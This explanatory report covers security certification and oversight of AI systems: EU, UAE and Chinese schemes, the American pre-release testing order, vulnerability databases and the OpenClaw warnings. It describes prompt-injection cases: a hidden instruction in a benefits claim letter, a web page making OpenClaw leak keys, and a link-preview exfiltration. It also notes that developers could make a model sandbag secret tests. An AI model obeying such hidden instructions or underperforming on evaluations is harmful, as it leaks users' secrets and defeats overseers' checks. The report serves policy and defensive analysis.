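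The scoring would also need to change. Rating an attack by the effort behind its first success underestimates the danger, because others can copy a successful letter without any skill. The EUCC already has separate rules for smart cards and for hardware in security boxes, and a committee could write another set for language models, though smart-card evaluators had decades of attacks to learn from.

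AI models are also harder to evaluate by inspection. At the assurance levels common for chips, laboratories read design documents and source code. A developer can hand over a model's weights too, but reading them does not explain why the model obeys one sentence and ignores another. The laboratory would have to rely more on attacking the model, and accreditation bodies would need a way to judge how well its staff do this. The security target would also have to name an exact model version, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would soon be selling a version the laboratory had not evaluated.

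Much of an AI system could be certified under the existing scheme with fewer changes. Several certificates in ENISA's register are for composite products, in which a laboratory evaluates an operating system running on a chip and reuses the chip's evaluation results. A vendor could similarly certify the software that controls the assistant's permissions and treat the language model as a component that an attacker may take over. The laboratory would check that even a hijacked model can open only the current applicant's record. The certificate would be useful as long as nobody advertised it as proof that the assistant's recommendations are trustworthy.

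### The UAE's national laboratory

The United Arab Emirates has gone straight to certifying AI systems. In May 2026 its Cyber Security Council announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab with Cisco, the American network company, and Open Innovation AI, a local software firm. Open Innovation AI (2026) describes tests of models, agents and applications for prompt injection, data leaks, tampered weights and risks from the tools that agents use. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark. Inc. Arabia's *UAE Cyber Security Council Unveils First National Lab To Certify AI Models* adds that developers in the country can apply before bringing a product to market.

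The laboratory is already operating, but neither account reports how many certification marks it has awarded. The announcement lists several texts the laboratory will use, including ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for management systems), NIST's risk management framework (a voluntary guide) and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attack techniques). None of these three contains passing scores for an AI agent. The Council or the laboratory must set those scores, and buyers will need to see them to know what the certification mark is worth.

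The laboratory aims to be analysing tens of thousands of agents a year within months, and Abed Benaichouche, the head of Open Innovation AI, expects "tens to hundreds of thousands". At 100,000 a year, it would analyse an average of about 274 agents a day.

Software could run a basic test at that pace. Sending 300 hostile inputs to each agent would mean about 82,000 inputs a day, or slightly less than one a second. If all 300 failed against an agent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, and attackers who adapt could succeed more often.

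Skilled testers could not keep up with 100,000 agents a year. Attacking each one freely for two days, as in the test of the benefits assistant, would take 200,000 working days. At 220 working days per person, the laboratory would need about 900 testers, and even 10,000 agents a year would require about 90. It could reserve this work for the riskiest agents, and 18 testers would be enough to cover 2% of the 100,000. Buyers would then need a way to tell which agents had been through the longer test, such as two different marks. Many of the agents may also be near copies of each other, which would reduce the work, although two copies with different permissions can carry quite different risks.

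Cisco and Open Innovation AI also supply the laboratory's testing tools, Cisco AI Defense and OI AI Security, both of which they sell. This arrangement makes sense because security companies see new attacks early, and a government that built its own tools would have started much later. In the EUCC, vendors also pay the private laboratories that test their products.

Both companies sell products that an applicant might use to pass the test. If the maker of a filter also supplies the attacks that test it, the filter will probably stop those attacks but may still miss others. An agent protected by a rival's filter could do worse in the test but be safer in use. Open Innovation AI also sells a platform on which customers run AI systems, so the laboratory may have to judge agents that run on its partner's product.

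The Council, which governs the laboratory, could limit these conflicts by deciding on each mark itself, using at least one set of attacks from an unconnected source and keeping the partners' staff away from cases that involve their products. It could also publish separate failure rates for agents with and without the partners' products, so that outsiders could check for favouritism. The announcement calls the assessments independent but mentions no accreditation and none of these safeguards.

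### Why the EU has no scheme for AI

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave the EU the power to create certification schemes for digital products, services and processes. The EU has since adopted one, the EUCC. The Commission asked ENISA to prepare it in 2019 and adopted it more than four years later, in January 2024, even though the scheme could build on a method that many countries already used. A cloud scheme that the Commission also requested in 2019 is still unfinished, mainly because governments disagreed over whether its top level should exclude providers subject to foreign law.

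An AI scheme would have had to join this queue without an established method to build on, since prEN 18282 is still a draft.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 20 January, would replace the 2019 law. The proposal lists the "stalled implementation" of certification among the four problems it aims to solve. An accompanying report attributed the schemes' poor uptake to delays in developing them, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). Under the proposal, ENISA would normally have one year after a request to prepare a draft scheme. Certification would stay voluntary, and schemes could also cover an organisation's overall security.

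A one-year limit would help with slow drafting. It would do less to resolve political disputes like the one over the cloud scheme, because governments can keep disagreeing after ENISA has delivered its draft. For AI, it might also produce a scheme whose tests nobody has tried out.

Industry groups mostly want certification to work better and remain optional. *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a position paper from German industry, calls the current way of developing schemes "impractical, slow, bureaucratic and costly" and favours focusing instead on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, asks lawmakers to make the certification framework useful. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) notes that a scheme can involve tools, auditable evidence and outside assessment, depending on the assurance level.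 These costs would burden a small vendor more than Cisco or Huawei. But companies also benefit from a voluntary system because it lets them avoid having a weak product tested.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, adopted its opinion *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) by 193 votes to none. The opinion criticises lengthy procedures and limited uptake, and calls for companies to "certify once, certify everywhere". Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the European Parliament's research service found gaps in the Commission's analysis of the proposal's effects. The Commission's own review board had rejected a first version of that analysis and approved a later one with reservations.

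National governments have generally supported the changes to certification. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records that they welcomed the voluntary nature of certification and wanted more say throughout the process. They also questioned some of the deadlines, so the one-year target may not be kept.

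The sharpest conflict concerns another part of the proposal, which would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, reported on 3 December that governments had dropped this power because they feared economic retaliation from China. The EU could still exclude individual suppliers. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that the original text gave mobile operators up to 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Both articles rely on Politico's reporting, not on a published Council text. If that reporting is right, the change removes one obstacle to passing the law, which also contains the certification reform.

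*Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026) reported in August that Parliament's lead lawmaker, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wants stronger certification. Under a provisional timetable in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026), the industry committee would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March. Parliament and Council must then agree on a common text. Even if the Commission requested an AI scheme on the day of the March vote and ENISA took exactly a year, the draft would arrive about three months after the AI Act's rules for benefits software take effect.

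### Certificates as proof under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

An EU scheme would matter to vendors because of Article 42 of the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme listed in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, much as they would if it followed a harmonised standard. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers, so a certificate for the software that controls the assistant's permissions would not create a presumption about data poisoning.

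None of the other four documents in the vendor's brochure can have this effect, because they come from outside the EU's certification framework. The UAE mark would not have it even if its laboratory had tested the assistant more thoroughly than a European laboratory would. The documents may still contain useful evidence.

Article 42 does not require anyone to get a certificate. For most high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, including decisions on benefits, the provider assesses its own system and signs the declaration of conformity. An outside body is involved mainly for biometric systems, and often only if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. The vendor of the benefits assistant could therefore legally sell it without an independent tester having attacked it.

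The Cyber Resilience Act goes further for some products. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 to hardware and software sold in the EU, and the amount of outside scrutiny depends on the type of product:

| Type of product | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The maker may assess its own product |
| Important, class I | Password managers, general-purpose voice assistants for smart homes | The maker may do so only if it applies suitable standards or has a suitable EU certificate |
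| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body, or an EU certificate at "substantial" or higher |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart-meter gateways | As for class II, until the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity shows this. Normally the AI Act's procedure applies, which for benefits software means self-assessment. For important and critical products, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the security requirements, so a vendor cannot use the AI Act to avoid an outside assessment.

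The benefits assistant is not on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of important products, so the vendor can assess it without an outside assessor if the town hall installs it on its own servers. If the vendor offers it only as an online service, the Act may not cover it. The Act's lists are based on the type of product rather than the harm it could do in a particular office, so a password manager faces more outside scrutiny than software that recommends whether a family gets housing support.

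### China's compulsory filing

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed approval before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The company assesses the service's security itself or hires a laboratory, files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and waits for a decision. By the end of March 2025, the Administration had completed filings for 346 services, while no certificates had yet been issued under the EU's EUCC scheme.

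The technical basis is GB/T 45654, a national standard in force since November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to judge whether an assessment is good enough. Unlike the European texts, it sets pass marks. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

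Fixed numbers make two laboratories more likely to reach the same verdict, and the limit on needless refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every question. But most of the 31 risks concern what the model may say, including political content, discrimination and infringement of rights. A chatbot could pass and still leak data when it reads a web page with hidden instructions. The question bank also measures answers to ordinary and provocative questions, and 90% would be a poor result against attackers who can repeat any method that works.

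A filing also has a different purpose from a certificate. A vendor seeks a certificate to convince customers, and a product without one can stay on the market. In China, a covered service cannot legally open to the public until its filing is complete. The filing requirement therefore covers companies that would never volunteer for review, and missing those companies is the main weakness of the EUCC. But the state decides which answers are acceptable, and the office that checks for security also controls political speech. A foreign buyer can't tell from a filing number how much of the review concerned security.

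### A certificate for the benefits assistant

The vendor repairs the caseworker's screen, and the laboratory repeats all 200 pairs of letters. The recommendation again changes in three pairs, and the screen now shows the hidden text every time. The laboratory also slips the tester's successful letter into the normal work of 12 caseworkers. Nine of them stop the claim and three approve it.

No EU scheme covers the assistant, so the vendor and the town hall hire a certification body to issue a private certificate, which has no special status under the AI Act. The vendor proposes the sentence "The benefits assistant is certified secure against AI attacks." The certification body refuses, because three of 12 caseworkers let a known attack through. It issues this instead:

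| Entry | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Object | Benefits assistant 3.2 as installed at this town hall, with the listed versions of both models, the system prompt and the permissions |
| Requirements | The three statements in the contract |
| Results | All 80 forbidden actions refused; 497 of 500 payslips read correctly; recommendation changed in three of 200 pairs, with the hidden text shown in all |
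| Free attack | One tester, two days; best letter succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts before the screen repair |
| Assumption | A caseworker reads every letter and makes the decision |
| Evidence for the assumption | Nine of 12 caseworkers stopped the tester's letter |
| Not examined | Original training data of the language model; upload page, which has a separate test report |

The certification body can confirm that the contract's three requirements are met, because the contract set no limit for the free attack or for the caseworkers. The town hall has to decide whether that is enough to launch. It requires a second caseworker to approve any claim whose letter contains hidden text, and asks the certification body to add this rule to the assumptions. It then publishes the whole table so that other town halls thinking of buying the assistant can see that the certificate depends on how their own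 staff work.

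## Examining the most capable models before release

The benefits assistant's certificate records how well one product resists attack. Some agencies also examine frontier models to learn what attackers could do with them. The developer gives the agency access before release, and the agency measures how well the model finds and exploits weaknesses in other computer systems. If a new model is much better at this than earlier ones, the agency can warn defenders. Hospitals and banks can also use the model to find their own flaws before criminals get a similar one.

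Evaluators often run these tests on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack does no real damage. They give the model a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and record how far it gets without human help, how long it takes and what it costs. Testing with the developer's safeguards switched off measures what the model can do, while testing with them on measures what an ordinary user could get it to do. A weak result is less conclusive than a strong one, because someone else may find a better way to use the same model.

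| | Certification | Examination before release |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this system resist attack? | How much could this model help someone attack other systems? |
| Yardstick | Written requirements | A level of hacking ability, which may be secret |
| Outcome | A certificate or a refusal | An assessment for the government and the developer |
| Left open | What the system could do to others | Whether outsiders can trick the model or steal its weights |

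A model that fails every hacking task can still obey an instruction hidden in a document it reads, such as a landlord's letter. If a vendor advertised its model as "government tested" after an examination of the model's hacking ability, buyers would learn nothing about how secure the product is.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to develop a classified benchmarking process, which is a set of secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

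The departments then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as coming just before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 31 March, the government could have access from 1 March. The order sets no interval between release to partners and release to the public.

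The order gives no agency the power to block a release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model even if the government dislikes the results.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways dangerous models could escape review. Major developers may decline to participate, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about several companies' models together in federal systems could attract attackers.

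### What the unpublished framework reportedly contains

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials went through it in meetings with selected companies the next day. Outsiders know its contents mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

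According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices review the models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, only a few employees may use them, and detailed logs record who does.

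Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release. The results then apply to a model very similar to the one users will get. But if the tests reveal a serious danger, the approaching launch date gives the developer little time to respond and a reason to argue that the danger is tolerable.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials were considering adding them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), but the framework would still depend on developers who want to please the US government. An industry adviser said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The gap is serious because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer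 can restrict a closed model after release.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). On 29 September, the White House published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. That accord is also voluntary, but it covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and does not replace the rules on testing.

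### Who takes part

The government has not published a list of participants. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, and its wording does not rule out others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement.

The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order does not entitle the NSA to that access.

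Developers also have a civilian route through NIST's centre, CAISSI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The web page announcing this soon disappeared without explanation, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the new framework to mirror the tests already under way. If it does, developers may have to go through similar tests twice, unless the NSA and CAISSI share their results.

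### European powers, British results

The European Union has stronger legal powers than the United States but fewer evaluators. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its AI Act powers over general-purpose models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU.

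The Commission plans to build up this expertise in two ways. It will propose criteria for the independent evaluators that developers hire under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. In 2027 it will also support a new EU evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity. This capacity will test what models can do and how well developers' safeguards work. Under the plan, the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, so it will not certify models.

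Two other measures are meant to help defenders use such models. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are due to write a "Blueprint" with criteria for deciding which European authorities, infrastructure operators, companies and researchers should get access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers won't have to follow it. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are due to set up a secure platform by the same date, where organisations can test AI models on tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform won't help an agency that a developer has refused access.

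The Blueprint should also include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. Less than four weeks before the Commission published the plan, the US government had barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's newest models.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes many of its findings. The European Commission's plan cites the institute's research, which it says suggests that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models can complete unaided has been doubling over months rather than years. Published findings like these help governments that have no early access to the models, which a classified American score cannot do.

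### How voluntary the American reviews are

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use altogether.

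On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

The order does not support that conclusion, and the export controls came from a separate legal power. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that a permit system would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. The GPT-5.6 case also happened before the framework was complete, so it may not show how the framework works. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its customers will probably hesitate to refuse a request, even one with no legal force. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate,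 but objects that the president can take such steps secretly and without rules from Congress.

The government says it chose a voluntary scheme because burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation. Informal pressure weakens that argument, because companies may wait for approval anyway. They then bear much of the burden of a licensing system without its usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

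A law could provide those protections. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order rejects licensing but creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which is what a compulsory system would need most. Compulsory review would cover American developers that would otherwise refuse to take part, but not open models released abroad.

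### What to keep secret

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and there are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. Foreign attackers could learn which abilities the government can detect.

These reasons do not apply to the whole framework, which also covers confidentiality, insider risks, intellectual property and the choice of partners. The order does not classify the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official's answer explains that the government can withhold the text, but not what harm publishing it would do.

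More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it, Semafor reported in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It then sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices because none had produced any documents, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

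Secrecy also creates practical problems. A small developer that officials did not brief cannot tell whether its next model would be covered, or what the developer would have to agree to. It is also unclear whether any allied governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The choice of those partners matters because early access is valuable. If a bank gets a model a month before its competitors, it can repair flaws they do not yet know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish selection criteria based on what a partner does. The government could publish these criteria, and the number of models it has examined, without revealing any test tasks.

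### An intelligence agency or a civilian tester

The NSA's knowledge of foreign hacking helps it judge whether a model has found something new or repeated a known method. But the NSA could use the flaws a model finds for its own spying, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. Under the order, the NSA director consults the head of CISA, among others, about which models are covered. The order does not name NIST there, although NIST has a consulting role in the scheme as a whole.

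The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation assumes the NSA has both roles, but the order is ambiguous. It states that the NSA director makes "such a determination", which could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both.

Its remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors could catch technical errors, but they would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the defence department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

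Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties want to strengthen the civilian side. Their bill would write CAISSI into law under its earlier name, CAISI, and create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. The centre's existence would no longer depend solely on the administration's discretion. But its standards would stay voluntary, so the bill alone would not settle which agency tests a model first.

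The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House, would make some outside checks compulsory. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire a licensed independent auditor. The auditor would check whether the company met these transparency rules, which is different from testing whether its model can break into a network.

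Using both kinds of tester is probably best. The NSA could run tests that depend on classified knowledge, while CAISI could run unclassified tests and publish the results. If their conclusions differed, each would have a reason to look for its own mistakes. This would take more staff and more of the developer's time, so the agencies would need to divide the tasks before the 30 days began.

### A new model for the benefits assistant

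The developer of the language model behind the benefits assistant announces a new version. A government institute reports that this version can break into a simulated office network without human help. The vendor wants to switch to the new version and sends the town hall the institute's report as evidence of quality.

The town hall concludes instead that the vendor has to install patches faster even if it keeps the old version, because attackers who get this model, or a similar one, may find flaws in the upload page sooner. The report does not describe how the model responds to hidden instructions. The certificate applies only to the old version, so the laboratory would have to repeat the tests with all 200 pairs of letters before any switch.

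The new version also makes a successful injection more dangerous. A hidden instruction that once produced a wrong recommendation might now direct a model that is skilled at hacking and already has access to the town hall's database tools. The town hall therefore asks the laboratory to repeat its tests of the 80 forbidden actions and to add a free attack, in which the testers assume an attacker fully controls the model and see what it can reach.

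## Watching for weaknesses and attacks

A test report describes one version of an AI system at the time it was tested. After launch, researchers find new weaknesses and attackers try new methods. A national cybersecurity agency has to learn about both early enough to warn people, but it can't look inside most of the systems it wants to protect. It relies on reports, public databases, internet scans and whatever companies choose to share.

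### Reports, databases and scans

Many warnings begin when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the product's maker, or to an incident response team that contacts the maker. The researcher usually keeps quiet until a patch is ready. The flaw then gets a number in the CVE list, an international register of publicly known vulnerabilities, so everyone can refer to it by the same name. *CVE-2026-33017*, a record from MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the register, describes a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building language-model applications. It gives the cause and the version that fixes the problem, 1.9.0, so administrators with older versions know to upgrade.

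The register leaves out unreported flaws, including those sold to attackers. It also misses some flaws in online services, because customers have no patch to install and the provider can repair its own servers without publishing anything.

CISA keeps a shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. An administrator with thousands of unpatched flaws can start with these. But the list can't help the first victims, because CISA can add a flaw only after attackers have used it and somebody has noticed.

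An agency can also look for exposed installations itself. Its software sends ordinary connection requests to millions of internet addresses and compares the replies with known patterns, such as a program's login page. The scan produces a count of installations and a list of their addresses, which network operators can use to contact the owners. It does not reach installations behind a firewall or show what an AI agent's owner allows the agent to do. The count is also approximate, because one installation may have several addresses.

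Some of the addresses belong to honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to record attacks. Honeypots give early evidence of attackers who try every address they can find. They are of little use against someone who chooses a specific victim, because they don't provide a real service, such as processing applications for housing support.

### Component inventories for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and the two main formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both. For the benefits assistant, it could include these entries:

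| Component | Entry | Use after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Text-recognition model | Name, version, source library and hash | Compare the hash with that of a known tampered copy |
| Language model | Developer, name and version | Find out whether the developer's warning applies |
| Fine-tuning data | Which town halls supplied the files, and when | Trace doctored files and the models trained on them |
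| Other software | Names and version numbers | Match them against the CVE list |

The entry for the language model has no hash because the vendor has never had the model file. If the developer changes the model without changing its name, the list becomes wrong and the vendor may not notice. An accurate list can still give false assurance, because a poisoned model has a name, version and hash like any other. The vendor updates the list only with each release, which is too infrequent to keep up with changes to the system prompt and permissions.

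Agencies seldom have lists of the software components in each product. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to list at least their products' main software components, but not to publish the list. An agency that collected the lists for every product used in local government could find all users of a flawed component within minutes, but anyone who stole the collection would learn which offices still used that component. It would be safer to leave the lists with the vendors and require them to answer an agency's query within a day, although the agency would then depend on each vendor's answer.

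### Attacks that only the host can detect

When a model runs on its developer's servers, an outside agency can observe little more than encrypted traffic to a well-known company. Only the developer can check what users asked the model to do and how it answered. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that Anthropic's own monitoring detected the campaign. The group used the model to attack others, but an attack on a hosted model itself would be just as hard to detect from outside. If the developer misses such an attack or doesn't disclose it, scans and public databases won't reveal it.

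CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 was meant to get companies to share information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. CISA developed it after two exercises with AI companies, other agencies and foreign partners. It lists what a company should send, such as the affected system, how the company noticed the problem and what it has done so far. CISA would then check the information and warn others. Sharing is voluntary, so companies have less reason to report incidents that would embarrass them.

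The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a permanent AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC passes warnings between companies in one sector, such as banking or water, and usually works with the government too. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. One private group, separate from the government's project, already uses the name AI-ISAC, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

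The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is a separate body managed by the Treasury, and its new platform takes in reports of flaws that people have found using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). The White House also wants the clearinghouse to reduce duplicate scanning. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), directs it to deal with "software vulnerabilities", a term that covers the Langflow flaw but may not cover a letter that tricks a language model.

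GOLD EAGLE coordinates repairs but does not order them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At the launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive reports or how the clearinghouse would work with CISA's existing programmes. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the official promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to give some help in deciding which flaws to patch first.

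Companies also worry about the legal consequences of sharing. A lawyer warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that a bank that reports its flaws to GOLD EAGLE could attract regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing, but is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

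The Department of Homeland Security's new forum for talks with infrastructure operators, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the liability protection its predecessor had, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. On 12 November the president's AI task force discussed how operators could report attacks without fear of legal trouble. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the discussion gave companies no new protection.

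### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that connects a language model to a user's messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations and acts on its own. People run it on their own computers or on rented servers. It appeared in November 2025, and by early February it had drawn two million visitors in a single week, according to its creator. Between 5 February and 13 March, three official Chinese bodies issued four notices about it:

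| Date in 2026 | Body | Main warning | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB, the industry ministry's vulnerability database | Default or wrong settings can lead to attacks and data leaks | Close unnecessary public access; review permissions; strengthen logins, encryption and auditing |
| 10 March | CNCERT, the national incident response team | Hidden instructions in web pages, accidental deletion of data, malicious plugins and known flaws | Keep the management port off the internet; isolate the agent; protect keys; keep logs; patch promptly |
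| 11 March | NVDB | Risks in offices, IT operations, personal assistance and financial trading | "Six dos and six don'ts", including official updates, minimal permissions and care with plugins |
| 13 March | Information centre of the Ministry of Public Security | More than 200,000 reachable installations worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China | Run the agent only on internal networks; use strong passwords; allow only approved commands |

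The first alert came early. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had by then begun renting out servers for OpenClaw, so the number of users was likely to grow. The next notice on the list came 33 days later and was more specific. According to CGTN, CNCERT explained that a web page could contain instructions that make the agent reveal its owner's keys.

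Meanwhile, companies and a state-backed platform were encouraging people to use OpenClaw. Tencent launched a set of OpenClaw products on 10 March. The next day, when the NVDB issued its list, the National Supercomputing Internet platform offered each user 10 million free tokens (units of text that a model processes) for OpenClaw, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The authorities also moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers in government agencies and state-run companies. The Hacker News, citing Bloomberg, says the ban reportedly extended to the families of military personnel.

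It is hard to tell whether the warnings worked. The Ministry of Public Security's centre published its count 36 days after the first alert, and numbers were still surging in Beijing, Shanghai and several provinces, according to Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*. The first alert did not stop the growth, though there might have been more exposed installations without it. A second count a few weeks later, using the same method, would have given some evidence about the March notices, but it would have missed most of the effect of the office ban because office computers are usually behind a firewall.

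The official count also excluded OpenClaw installations that were not exposed to the public internet, though these could still be attacked. The Hacker News describes one such attack, found by the security company PromptArmor. The agent reads a page with hidden instructions that make it write a link to the attacker's website, with the user's secrets in the address. The messaging app automatically opens the link to show a preview, which sends the secrets to the attacker before the user clicks anything.

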